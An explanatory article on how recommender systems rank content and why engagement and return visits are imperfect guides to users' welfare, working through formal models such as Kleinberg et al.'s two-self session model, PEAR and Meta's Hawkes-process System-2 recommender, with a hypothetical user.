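# How recommender systems can pursue users' long-run welfare without measuring their preferences directly

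## What does a recommender optimise, and why is user welfare hard to put into it?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to browse. Recommenders order the posts on Facebook, X and LinkedIn and suggest videos on YouTube, films on Netflix and products on Amazon. The field took shape in the 1990s. GroupLens, an influential system from 1994, collected readers' ratings of news items, matched each reader with others of similar taste, and recommended what those others had rated highly. *Recommender Systems* (Castells and Jannach, 2023) explains that research has since moved from ratings that people give on purpose to records of what they viewed or bought. These records can be noisier, because people sometimes dislike what they buy.

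In the textbook formulation, a recommender has a function f(u, i) that assigns a number to each pair of user u and item i, and it recommends the item with the largest number. This number is usually called "utility", but it could represent any quantity, such as a predicted star rating, the chance of a click or the provider's profit. A recommender's objective is the quantity its designers build it to maximise. Most large platforms rely mainly on quick reactions such as clicks and watch time. A rival proposal is to use slower evidence, such as whether people come back over weeks or months.

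### The ranking pipeline

Platforms build a feed in stages. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes the stages for short videos on Facebook. The system first gathers candidates, such as reels from accounts the user follows and reels similar to ones the user has interacted with. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to between 10 and 100. (Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* gives a figure of about 1,000 for Facebook's Video tab.) Further models predict how long the user will watch each remaining reel, whether they will like it or hide it, and whether they will go on watching reels after opening it. Finally, the system computes a single score for each reel and sorts by it. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the same structure for LinkedIn's feed, which serves 1.2 billion members.

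The core of the score is typically a weighted sum, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, who wrote up a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms:

score(u, i) = w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + … + wₖpₖ(u, i)

Each p is the predicted probability that user u will take a certain action on item i, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. The full ranking formula often has hundreds more terms and adjustments.

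X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, and −234 for reporting it. Each weight multiplies the probability of an action, not the number of times it happens, and the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. X's developers added a note the next day to correct the many readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.01 to the score and the possible report subtracts about 0.005. These weights may change. When the company, then called Twitter, first published such a formula in 2023, it kept the weights in a separate file because engineers adjusted them so often, as Knight First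 Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out.

A hypothetical example shows how much the weights matter. Marta opens a video app, and an initial filter leaves two candidates, a compilation of kitchen accidents and a lesson on adjusting bicycle gears. The platform predicts three reactions she might have to each.

| Video | Finishes it | Likes it | Saves it | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 1, 5 |
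|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen accidents | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Bicycle gears | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.55 |

With equal weights, the accidents rank first. If the platform raises the weight on saving from 1 to 5, the lesson ranks first, and the order flips once that weight passes about 1.84. Neither Marta nor the predictions about her have changed, so the order differs only because the platform values a save more.

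A platform can pursue different metrics at different levels, so saying that it "maximises clicks" or "maximises retention" is too simple. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels. Executives may set daily active users as the company-wide goal. A team may answer for six to twelve months of work by comparing its users with a holdout, a group that did not receive the new features. Engineers decide whether to launch a change after an experiment of a week or two. The ranking formula itself uses predictions such as the probability of a click. A company can therefore care a good deal about return visits at the executive level while its ranking formula leaves them out.

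Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that nobody has a good way to connect one decision about what to show a user with its long-term effect, whereas platforms learn immediately whether the user reacted to each post. Platforms could in principle search for the weights that bring people back most, but this requires many large, long experiments. Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates from ordinary usage data are distorted by hidden differences between users.

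### Engagement, retention, preference and welfare

Suppose Marta opens the app to learn about her gears. She watches the lesson and then eleven accident clips, likes two of the clips, and puts the phone down at 10:40.

The platform logs both engagement and retention. Engagement is her immediate recorded behaviour: the clicks, the two likes and the hundred minutes. Retention is whether she comes back, how soon and how often, for example the next day or on five days of the following week.

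To infer from its logs what Marta wanted, the platform needs an assumption. One is revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they want, so if Marta watched eleven clips, she wanted eleven clips. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, objects that a person may finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear, or to check whether it is true, and that watch time alone cannot reliably distinguish these reasons. Meta's own data give the objection some support. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when Facebook asked Reels viewers how well a video matched their interests, its earlier rules of thumb for identifying true interests had a precision of only 48.3%, meaning that viewers disagreed with more than half of the matches. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes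 a study that compared the X feeds of 715 users with the values they had professed in a questionnaire. The ranking was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. This mismatch doesn't establish which posts people would have picked, because the questionnaire asked about their values and not about particular posts.

A user's reflective preference is what they would endorse after informed, unhurried thought. If Marta looked through the list of Wednesday's videos on Saturday morning, she might be glad she watched the lesson and two of the clips but wish she had skipped the other nine.

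A user's welfare is how well her life goes as a result of using the system. It includes the working gears, the laughter and the lost hour of sleep, and no log records it directly. It also depends on her outside option, which is what she would have done instead of using the platform. The same hundred minutes may count as a loss if she would otherwise have phoned her sister, or as a gain if she would have lain awake worrying about work. The outside option also affects the logs, because people with little else to do may return to a feed that gives them very little.

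### Why platforms seldom measure reflective preference

The obvious remedy is to ask users. Facebook asks a single question, answered on a scale from 1 to 5, in a random share of viewing sessions each day. This yields thousands of answers daily, which Meta still calls "extremely sparse" for a service of its size. To cover everyone else, a platform has to train a model to predict what people would have answered. One company at the workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, where 1 is a perfect match. The predictions therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared).

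The answers also depend on the wording of the question. People can respond quite differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" when asked about the same post. Several participants in the workshop found it hard to get ratings below 4 on a five-point scale, because a half-minute video can easily be "worth your time". YouTube once used a scale that ran from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding", so most of the options were positive.

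User controls, such as buttons for "see less like this", are always available, but on most platforms at most a few per cent of users touch them, not counting following an account. How people use them is also weak evidence of their considered judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document from 2021, taken from a court case, about a setting that hides the count of likes. Only 0.72% of users switched the setting on when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. The gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in what people wanted; most of them presumably never thought about it. Since October 2026, Facebook has accepted requests in users' own words, which is easier than searching through menus, but Trattner notes that better controls do nothing for people who never open the settings.

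Timing is perhaps the deepest difficulty. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a survey at Meta that appeared immediately after a video so that viewers didn't have to rely on memory. This is sound practice for learning how a video felt, but it collects answers before viewers have had time to reflect. Marta finds out whether the lesson was any good when she works on the bicycle, perhaps two weeks later, and whether the accident clips were a mistake when her alarm goes off, but nobody surveys her at those times.

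### Rewarding what appears slowly

The proposal examined here tries to make up for the shortage of considered answers by using slow signals, which are behavioural measures that take days to months to appear, such as retention or a lasting listening habit. It relies on the idea that value to the user outlasts impulse. The accident clips can keep Marta watching tonight without giving her any reason to come back, while the lesson, if it works, gives her one. A system rewarded when she returns would then learn to show more lessons without having to ask her what she thinks. Formal versions of the idea divide the user into an impulsive self (System 1) and a forward-looking self (System 2), and treat return visits as mainly System 2's choice.

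Some evidence suggests that short-term and long-term measures can give opposite results. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, watch time had fallen by 0.5%, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout. A company that decided at three weeks would have dropped the change.

Much of what wins clicks probably also brings people back, so it is easy to overstate the contrast between quick and slow. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues about long-running experiments that gave some users a mostly chronological feed instead of the usual ranking. Those users spent less time on the service and came back less, and the gap persisted for months or years. The usual rankings used much besides predicted engagement, so the experiments support this conclusion without isolating the effect of predicted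 engagement.

A ranker that only predicts tonight's reactions cannot chase next month's visit. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem: a system acts, observes what follows, receives rewards along the way, and gradually learns which actions lead to the largest total over time. Here the action is a choice of what to show, and the reward is the objective as the system receives it, step by step. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by means of a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the system maximises

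G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is tonight's reward, r₁ tomorrow's, and so on. Suppose the accident clips earn a reward of 1 tonight and nothing afterwards, while the lesson earns 0.4 tonight and 1 more when Marta returns on its account thirty days later. With γ = 0.9 the return visit shrinks to 0.9³⁰, about 0.04, and the clips win by 1 to 0.44. With γ = 0.99 it keeps about 0.74 of its value, and the lesson wins by 1.14 to 1. The discount factor is a setting that engineers pick, not a measurement of Marta's patience. Nor does a high γ make the reward a better one: if the reward is watch time, a far-sighted system will pursue watch time over many months.

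### Three claims about slow signals

Supporters of slow signals can mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The most modest claim is that slow signals, such as how often someone returns over a month, predict long-run use. If Marta comes back on most days this month, she will probably still be using the app in the autumn. A platform can check this from its own logs, but it can't tell from them whether she returns out of habit or because she values the app.

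A bolder claim is that slow signals track user welfare, so that a ranking change that brings people back more often also improves their lives. This may not hold for Marta, who could return every night for a year and sleep badly throughout, or fix her gears after one good lesson and no longer need the app. To test the claim, researchers need data from outside the logs and a comparison with what users would do without the app, and the effects tend to be small. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a twentieth of the usual spread between people) over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change and found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and users from whom it had been withheld for six months. Such results do not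 prove that feeds have no effect on welfare, since experiments on individual users miss effects on publishers and on society at large. But with effects this small, a welfare term would give engineers very little guidance from week to week.

The remaining claim is that slow signals match reflective preference, so that people return to what they would endorse on consideration. Reflective preference can also differ from welfare. On Saturday Marta may condemn nine clips that gave her the rest she needed, or endorse a diet she saw on the app that is making her ill. The study by Bakhshi and colleagues gives a reason for caution about whether slow signals match reflective preference. They tried to predict whether users would return the next day, starting from a model that already had 28 days of each user's behaviour and was right 78% of the time. Adding the user's answer to "How likely or unlikely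 are you to return" for more posts like this one raised accuracy to 83%. Adding the answer to "Was this video worth your time?" left it at 78%, so users' opinions of the video did not improve on the prediction from their past behaviour. But the study measured return after a single day, and viewers gave their opinion as soon as the video ended, so the result does not show how return over months relates to a judgement that someone has had time to form.

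## Why is time spent a poor guide to what users value?

A platform that takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users is relying on revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a model to find out when this inference fails. They assume that the platform aims only to make its users better off, so failures in the model come from users doing things they don't want to do, rather than from advertising or greed. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, while she is hoping that someone will take it away.

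### A user with two selves

The model splits the user into the forward-looking System 2 and the impulsive System 1. Kleinberg and colleagues treat System 2's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a starting assumption and not a result. The user watches a stream of items one after another, and four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to System 2 while it is still interested.
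- W is the value of the outside option, which the user gives up for every item she watches.
- q is the probability, after each item, that System 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to System 1. When it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the moreishness of the content.

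System 2 also decides whether the user opens the app at all, taking into account that System 1 may keep her there too long.

A session has two phases. In the first, System 2 still wants more. This phase ends after each item with probability 1 − q, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item brings a net gain of v − W, for an expected total of (v − W)/(1 − q).

In the second phase, System 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to System 1. If the last item she wanted had no such appeal, she leaves at once. Otherwise she watches another, and then perhaps another, so the expected number of unwanted items is p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). Each one costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the two phases together gives:

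expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula comes out negative, she never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8 for Marta, the cyclist with a weakness for accident clips. The platform then makes its content steadily more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness p | Items she wants | Items she doesn't want | Session length | Utility |
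|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When p rises to 5/6, Marta's sessions are twice as long, but she is no longer any better off than if she had spent the evening elsewhere. If p rose any further, she would quit. An engineer who sees only session length would think p = 5/6 is the best setting.

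Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this does not depend on the particular numbers. If a platform can vary only p, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. While she still gains something from a visit, the platform can make its content slightly more moreish and keep her longer without driving her away.

### Why session data cannot settle the matter

Better content lengthens sessions too. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 because the videos hold Marta's considered interest for longer, her average session length and her utility both grow from 5 to 10. A platform can't tell from an average session of ten items whether her utility is 10 or 0.

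Studying the full distribution of session lengths instead of the average doesn't solve the problem, because in this model swapping the values of p and q leaves the distribution unchanged. With v = 4 and W = 1, Marta gains 14 per session when q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, but only 2 when those values are swapped. Session length also doesn't depend on v, provided v is high enough for her to visit.

Making content as unappealing to System 1 as possible would not always help users, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v rises by the same amount as p, starting from v = 2 at p = 0, with W = 1 and q = 0.8 as before. Marta's utility rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9, where her sessions are the longest in this range. Longer sessions therefore indicate higher utility only until p reaches about 0.55.

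Long sessions can mislead even when System 1 plays no part. Marta might learn to adjust her gears from excellent lessons or from a padded series, with W = 1 and p = 0 in both cases. If the excellent lessons have v = 4 and q = 0.5, she watches 2 items and gains 6. If the padded series has v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, she watches 10 items but gains only 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content with the longest sessions isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds System 2's interest for longer at a lower value per item. They also prove that if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising session length comes close to maximising utility. But a platform can't confirm either condition from session lengths alone.

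Experiments with the interface could provide some of the missing evidence. If a platform inserts a suggested break and many people leave at once, the session probably no longer had value for System 2. If autoplay extends viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science lessons, the gossip is probably more moreish. Both inferences depend on the designer being right about how breaks and autoplay affect people. Another family of models divides the motives for watching into enrichment and temptation, and uses a few direct answers from users to tell them apart.

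Users can sometimes solve the problem themselves by training the feed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies when this works in a related model, where System 2 decides whether to open an item and System 1 decides how long to stay with it. Suppose that accident clips hold Marta for ten minutes on average and gear lessons for four. An algorithm that maximises viewing time will favour the clips unless she opens them less than 40% of the time. Each time she refuses a clip, she gives up a little fun now for a better feed later, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that users who plan beyond a critical horizon can steer the algorithm, while the rest get a feed that serves the algorithm's objective. That horizon can be long, but it shrinks considerably if users can signal their lack of interest with little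 effort, such as one extra click.

### What return visits would show

The model of Kleinberg and colleagues is awkward for anyone who hopes that slow signals will correct the fault. In the first table, Marta opens the app every evening whether she gains 5, 4, 1 or nothing. Participation is all or nothing, so her retention is perfect until the moment she leaves for good, and the platform gets no warning. (The return-time model in the next section avoids this by letting the timing of her visits depend on the value she got from earlier ones.)

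Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the number of users can be a warning sign if people have different outside options. To see how good a sign it is, keep v = 2 and q = 0.8, but let W vary evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. This could describe a population, or just Marta if she has better things to do on some evenings than on others. For Marta, the share of visits in the table is how often she comes.

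| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Share who visit | Items per person, counting absentees | Average utility, counting absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 61% | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 21% | 3.0 | 0.3 |

A platform that looked only at the users who visited would see visits get longer with each row of the table. Counting the users who stay away helps, because falling attendance eventually outweighs the longer visits. But nobody leaves until p reaches 0.625, and by then average utility has already fallen by a third, from 5 to about 3.3. Total consumption also peaks at that point, so a platform that maximised consumption across all users would settle there.

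People with the best outside options leave first. At p = 0.9, only visitors whose outside option is worth less than about 0.71 remain.

Even this late warning works only if users correctly judge what a visit is worth to them. If Marta overestimates it, she will keep opening the app even when it leaves her worse off. The model also treats her tastes as fixed, but real habits grow with use. Kleinberg and colleagues identify habit formation as a gap for future work.

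### How engagement misleads when users are consistent

Impulse causes much of the damage in the model above. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows that a platform can fail its users badly even if they always choose what they like best. In the paper's model, the platform recommends two items on each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have the same basic value V for everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − f)/f to a small fraction f of users, the enthusiasts, and −1 to everyone else, so their average value is zero. If 5% of users are enthusiasts, each of them values a niche item at 19. Choosing neither is also worth zero on average, and a random term shifts the value of every option from visit to visit.

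Engagement in this model is the share of visits on which the user picks something. When V = 1, users shown two popular items pick one on 84% of visits. If the platform replaces one of those items with a niche item, the rate rises to nearly 100% for enthusiasts but falls to 76% for everyone else. Only one user in twenty is an enthusiast, so overall engagement falls.

Two popular items give an average utility of 1.86 per visit. The enthusiasts' enjoyment of niche items adds 0.95 (5% of 19) to the average for the whole population. Engagement reflects almost none of this gain, because a pick counts once whether the user finds the item mildly pleasant or adores it.

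Besbes and colleagues prove that, for any given discount factor below 1, recommending only popular items maximises engagement if enthusiasts are rare enough. Giving more weight to future engagement therefore does not by itself fix the mistake. The same result applies to retention if each visit in the model stands for an evening and "neither" means leaving the app closed. Engagement is then the number of evenings on which someone returns, and a platform that maximised it would still never show the niche items.

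Their alternative policy, PEAR, starts by recommending one popular and one niche item. After each visit, it updates the probability that the user is an enthusiast, and if that probability falls below its starting value, it switches to popular items only. When enthusiasts are very rare, a single visit without the user choosing a niche item ends this trial. With V = 1, 91% of non-enthusiasts end it on their first visit, so the trial does little harm. The next table compares PEAR with a policy of always recommending popular items.

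| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

PEAR never measures how much anyone enjoys an item. Users' picks reveal little about that, but they are enough to identify enthusiasts, who enjoy the right items once they are shown them. PEAR does need to know V and f in advance, so Besbes and colleagues also simulated a simpler policy, DICE, which recommends mixed pairs for a fixed number of visits and then sticks to whichever type the user picked more often. When few people liked niche items and the platform was patient, DICE also gave up very little engagement for a large gain in utility.

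The gain of about 50% depends on the assumption that enthusiasts become keener as they become rarer, so that their share of the total benefit never shrinks. It also depends on how good the popular items are. With V = 3 instead of 1, the gain for a very patient platform falls to about 27%. The 50% figure is therefore not an estimate for any real platform. The policies also rely on users choosing what they value. If Marta kept choosing accident clips on impulse, DICE would classify her as an enthusiast and show her only accident clips.

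### What Twitter users said about their feeds

These models show how engagement and value can diverge, but finding out whether they do requires data from real feeds. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter in February 2023, before it became X, with 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all these tweets in random order and answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

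People could take part up to four times, and they completed 1,730 surveys in total. The supplement to the 2023 preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues breaks down the answers.

| Tweets | Order | Yes | Indifferent | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Most recent first | 62.6% | 24.0% | 13.4% |
| All | Twitter's ranking | 64.8% | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Political | Most recent first | 59.8% | 24.0% | 16.2% |
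| Political | Twitter's ranking | 55.7% | 22.4% | 22.0% |

Across all tweets, people slightly preferred Twitter's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with its ranking than with a chronological feed. The extra time therefore came with almost no improvement in people's ratings of the tweets overall, and with lower ratings for the political ones.

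Twitter's ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Readers reported feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranking would make people happier and reduce the three negative emotions, because platforms test their rankings for retention, and people should be more likely to return if they feel good. This prediction was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the data did not support. The audit did not track return visits, but its results give little support to the idea that testing for retention removes content that upsets people.

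The audit has several weaknesses as a test of engagement ranking. Its participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They answered on the spot, in a survey that took about half an hour, so their answers are closer to reflective preference than clicks are, but still fall short of it. The three answer options also don't capture how strongly people felt, much as picks don't in the model of Besbes and colleagues. Engagement may not have been the only influence on the ranking, either. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked lists and only 151 times in the chronological ones. The news outlet Platformer reported at the time that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which Musk denied.

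Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new lists contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's selection. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by people's stated wishes may therefore make a feed feel better to them while narrowing what they see.

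People may spend time on posts they don't want because the posts make them curious. Stalinski's *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* reports a field experiment that hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Users spent less time on those platforms and moved some of their activity to others. In a separate survey experiment, toxic content increased engagement by making people curious. People may also spend time arguing with posts. Petrova's *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026) reports that researchers suggest X promotes posts that conflict with users' values because users reply to posts they dislike.

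People do not seem to need toxic posts to enjoy a platform. In an experiment described by Northwestern (2026), a feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

Averages can also hide large differences between users. YouGov's US poll *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46% of respondents preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. A platform that adds up time spent gives these heavy users the most influence over its decisions, but it can't tell from the total whether they stay because the ranking serves them well or because they find it hard to stop.

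## Can return visits separate value from impulse?

In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and two colleagues, all at Meta, studied when people come back to a platform rather than how long they stay. They built a model of return visits on the idea that value outlasts impulse. They proved that if people behave as the model assumes, a platform can work out what a user values from what she saw and when she returned.

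The model keeps System 1 and System 2 from the previous section's session model, but drops its all-or-nothing rule for visiting. Good sessions now make Marta visit more often, and bad sessions make her visit less often.

### Visits that lead to more visits

The model is a Hawkes process, which describes events that make further events more likely for a while. The statistician Alan Hawkes introduced it in 1971, and seismologists use it for aftershocks. In its simplest form, the rate at which a user opens the app at time t is

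λ(t) = μ + Σ αβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

where the sum covers all past visits and tᵢ is the time of visit i.

- μ is the base rate, at which she would open the app without any push from earlier visits.
- α is the average number of extra visits that one visit directly triggers.
- β is the speed at which the effect of a visit fades. A higher β brings the extra visits sooner but doesn't change how many there are.

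If α were above 1, each visit would lead to more than one other on average, and visits would multiply without limit. When α is below 1, the user averages μ/(1 − α) visits per unit of time in the long run. With μ = 0.3 and α = 0.5, for example, she averages 0.6 visits per unit of time, twice her base rate.

Agarwal and colleagues give every visit two effects, one for each self:

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − tᵢ)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − tᵢ))]

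The terms marked 1 describe impulse and those marked 2 describe utility, which is the paper's word for value to System 2. The model assumes that β₁ is larger than β₂, so impulse fades faster. The simulations in the paper mostly use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If both strengths, α₁ and α₂, are 0.25, one visit adds the following amounts to the rate:

| Time since the visit | Impulsive term | Utility term |
|---|---|---|
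| 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.46 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.034 |

Over the long run, each term accounts for 0.25 extra visits. A platform that only counted visits would find the two effects equally strong, so it could only tell them apart by when the visits happen. The paper doesn't specify the unit of time. If it is a day, the impulsive effect halves about every 4 hours and the utility effect about every 17 hours. If it is a week, the half-lives are about 29 hours for the impulsive effect and 5 days for the utility effect.

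### From visit times to a ranking

The strengths α₁ and α₂ depend on what the user saw. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the platform already has a vector v, or list of numbers, describing each item's features. Each user has two vectors, u₁ for moreishness and u₂ for utility. The platform calculates how well an item matches each one by multiplying the corresponding entries and adding up the results, which gives v·u₁ and v·u₂. For a whole session, it uses the average of the items' vectors. A function φ then converts each match into a strength. In the simulations, φ(x) = (x + 1)/4, which turns a match between −1 and 1 into a strength between 0 and 0.5, so the two strengths never add up to more than 1.

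The platform chooses the values of u₁, u₂, μ, β₁ and β₂ that make the observed visit times most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. It then ranks items by v·u₂ alone. The platform may use clicks and watch time to help describe the items, but not to estimate the user's two vectors.

Suppose that items have just two features, slapstick and instruction. An accident clip is (1, 0) and a gear lesson is (0, 1). Marta's moreishness vector is (0.8, −0.4) and her utility vector is (−0.2, 0.6). With decay rates of 4 and 1, the two kinds of session have these effects on her visits:

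| Session | α₁ | α₂ | Added rate at once | After 1 time unit | After 2 | Extra visits triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident clips | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.107 | 0.028 | 0.65 |
| Gear lessons | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.158 | 0.054 | 0.55 |

The clips trigger more return visits than the lessons, but the lessons rank first because their match with u₂ is 0.6, while the clips' match is −0.2. The method therefore uses return visits as evidence about what Marta values and does not aim to maximise them.

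### Why timing is enough in theory

The main theorem concerns identifiability, meaning that different sets of parameters never produce the same pattern of visits. Agarwal and colleagues rely on a classic result that a sum of exponential curves with different decay rates can be split up in only one way. A graph makes this plausible. If Marta often has the same kind of session, the platform can plot on a logarithmic scale how the extra visits tail off afterwards. Long after the session, the impulsive effect has vanished and the graph is a straight line, whose slope gives β₂ and whose height gives α₂. The platform can then subtract that line's contribution and get β₁ and α₁ from what remains near the start. By repeating this for sessions with different content, it can find the two vectors that best fit all the strengths, much as in linear regression. Another theorem shows that maximum likelihood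 estimates approach the true values as the data grow.

The method fails if β₁ and β₂ are equal, because the two effects then merge into a single curve, (α₁ + α₂)βe^(−βt), and visit times reveal only the sum of u₁ and u₂. Return visits are then no more informative than engagement, which Agarwal and colleagues assume also reflects that sum.

The theorem shows that a platform can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but treating the slow effect as value relies on the assumption that value lasts longer. If Marta came back every week to follow a celebrity feud she was ashamed to care about, the feud would score highly on utility.

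### What people see must not depend on when they came

Some of the theorem's conditions are fairly mild. For instance, sessions must vary enough to cover every feature, and the feed must stay the same for at least one short interval. The most demanding condition is that a session's content must not depend on when the user visited before. Agarwal and colleagues call this assumption crucial, and their simulations satisfy it by picking items at random.

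Deployed systems routinely break this rule. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists how often a person has opened the app in the past seven days among the signals used to predict whether they will skip the first post. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes training separate ranking policies for highly active and less active users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Even Agarwal and colleagues' method would break the rule once a platform used it, because the platform would choose new items using a vector estimated from past visits.

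When the feed depends on past visits, the estimates can still be accurate, but this is no longer guaranteed. They are least reliable when the feed and the visits both respond to something the model leaves out. Suppose Marta is on holiday and opens the app ten times a day. The ranking responds to her frequent early visits by showing her accident clips. She keeps returning all week because she has free time, but the logs show the clips followed by a long run of visits, so the estimate of what she values shifts towards clips.

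A field experiment on another short-video platform illustrates how visits and content can affect each other. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. The platform boosted these videos only between 1 and 5 a.m., so people's chance of seeing them depended on when they opened the app. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks afterward. Luo and colleagues argue that people's responses showed they wanted more celebrity content than they had been shown, and that the recommender then changed their later feeds. If lasting effects were taken as a sign of value, the campaign would count as a success, even though it increased the late-night viewing it was meant to reduce.

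A platform could restore the missing independence for part of its data by filling some sessions with randomly chosen items. But those sessions would be worse for users, and the method needs a great many of them.

### What the simulations found

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data they generated from the model itself. They simulated one user at a time, with a catalogue of 1,000 items, vectors of 10 numbers and a base rate of 0.3. Each session contained between one and six items.

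They first checked whether the method could recover the parameters they had set. The error in the estimates fell as the number of sessions grew, and the method correctly distinguished the moreishness vector from the utility vector.

They then held β₂ at 1 and varied the gap between the two decay rates. With no gap, the errors in both user vectors were very high, although the estimates of the base rate and the decay rates were still reasonable. The errors dropped sharply as the gap widened and levelled off when β₁ reached 4. So at the paper's usual setting of 4 and 1, the method already works about as well as it can. Real decay rates could be much closer together, and curves with similar decay rates are hard to separate without a lot of data.

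Two further experiments compared ranking by the estimated u₂ with ranking by u₁ + u₂, a proxy for engagement. The measure was φ(v·u₂) for the average of the ten top-ranked items, which has a maximum of 0.5. Ranking by u₂ reached that maximum however much moreishness and utility conflicted. Ranking by the sum did well when the two were aligned, but lost almost half of the possible utility as soon as they were slightly opposed. An item unrelated to what the user values scores 0.25, so a loss of half means that the top ten items were irrelevant to the user.

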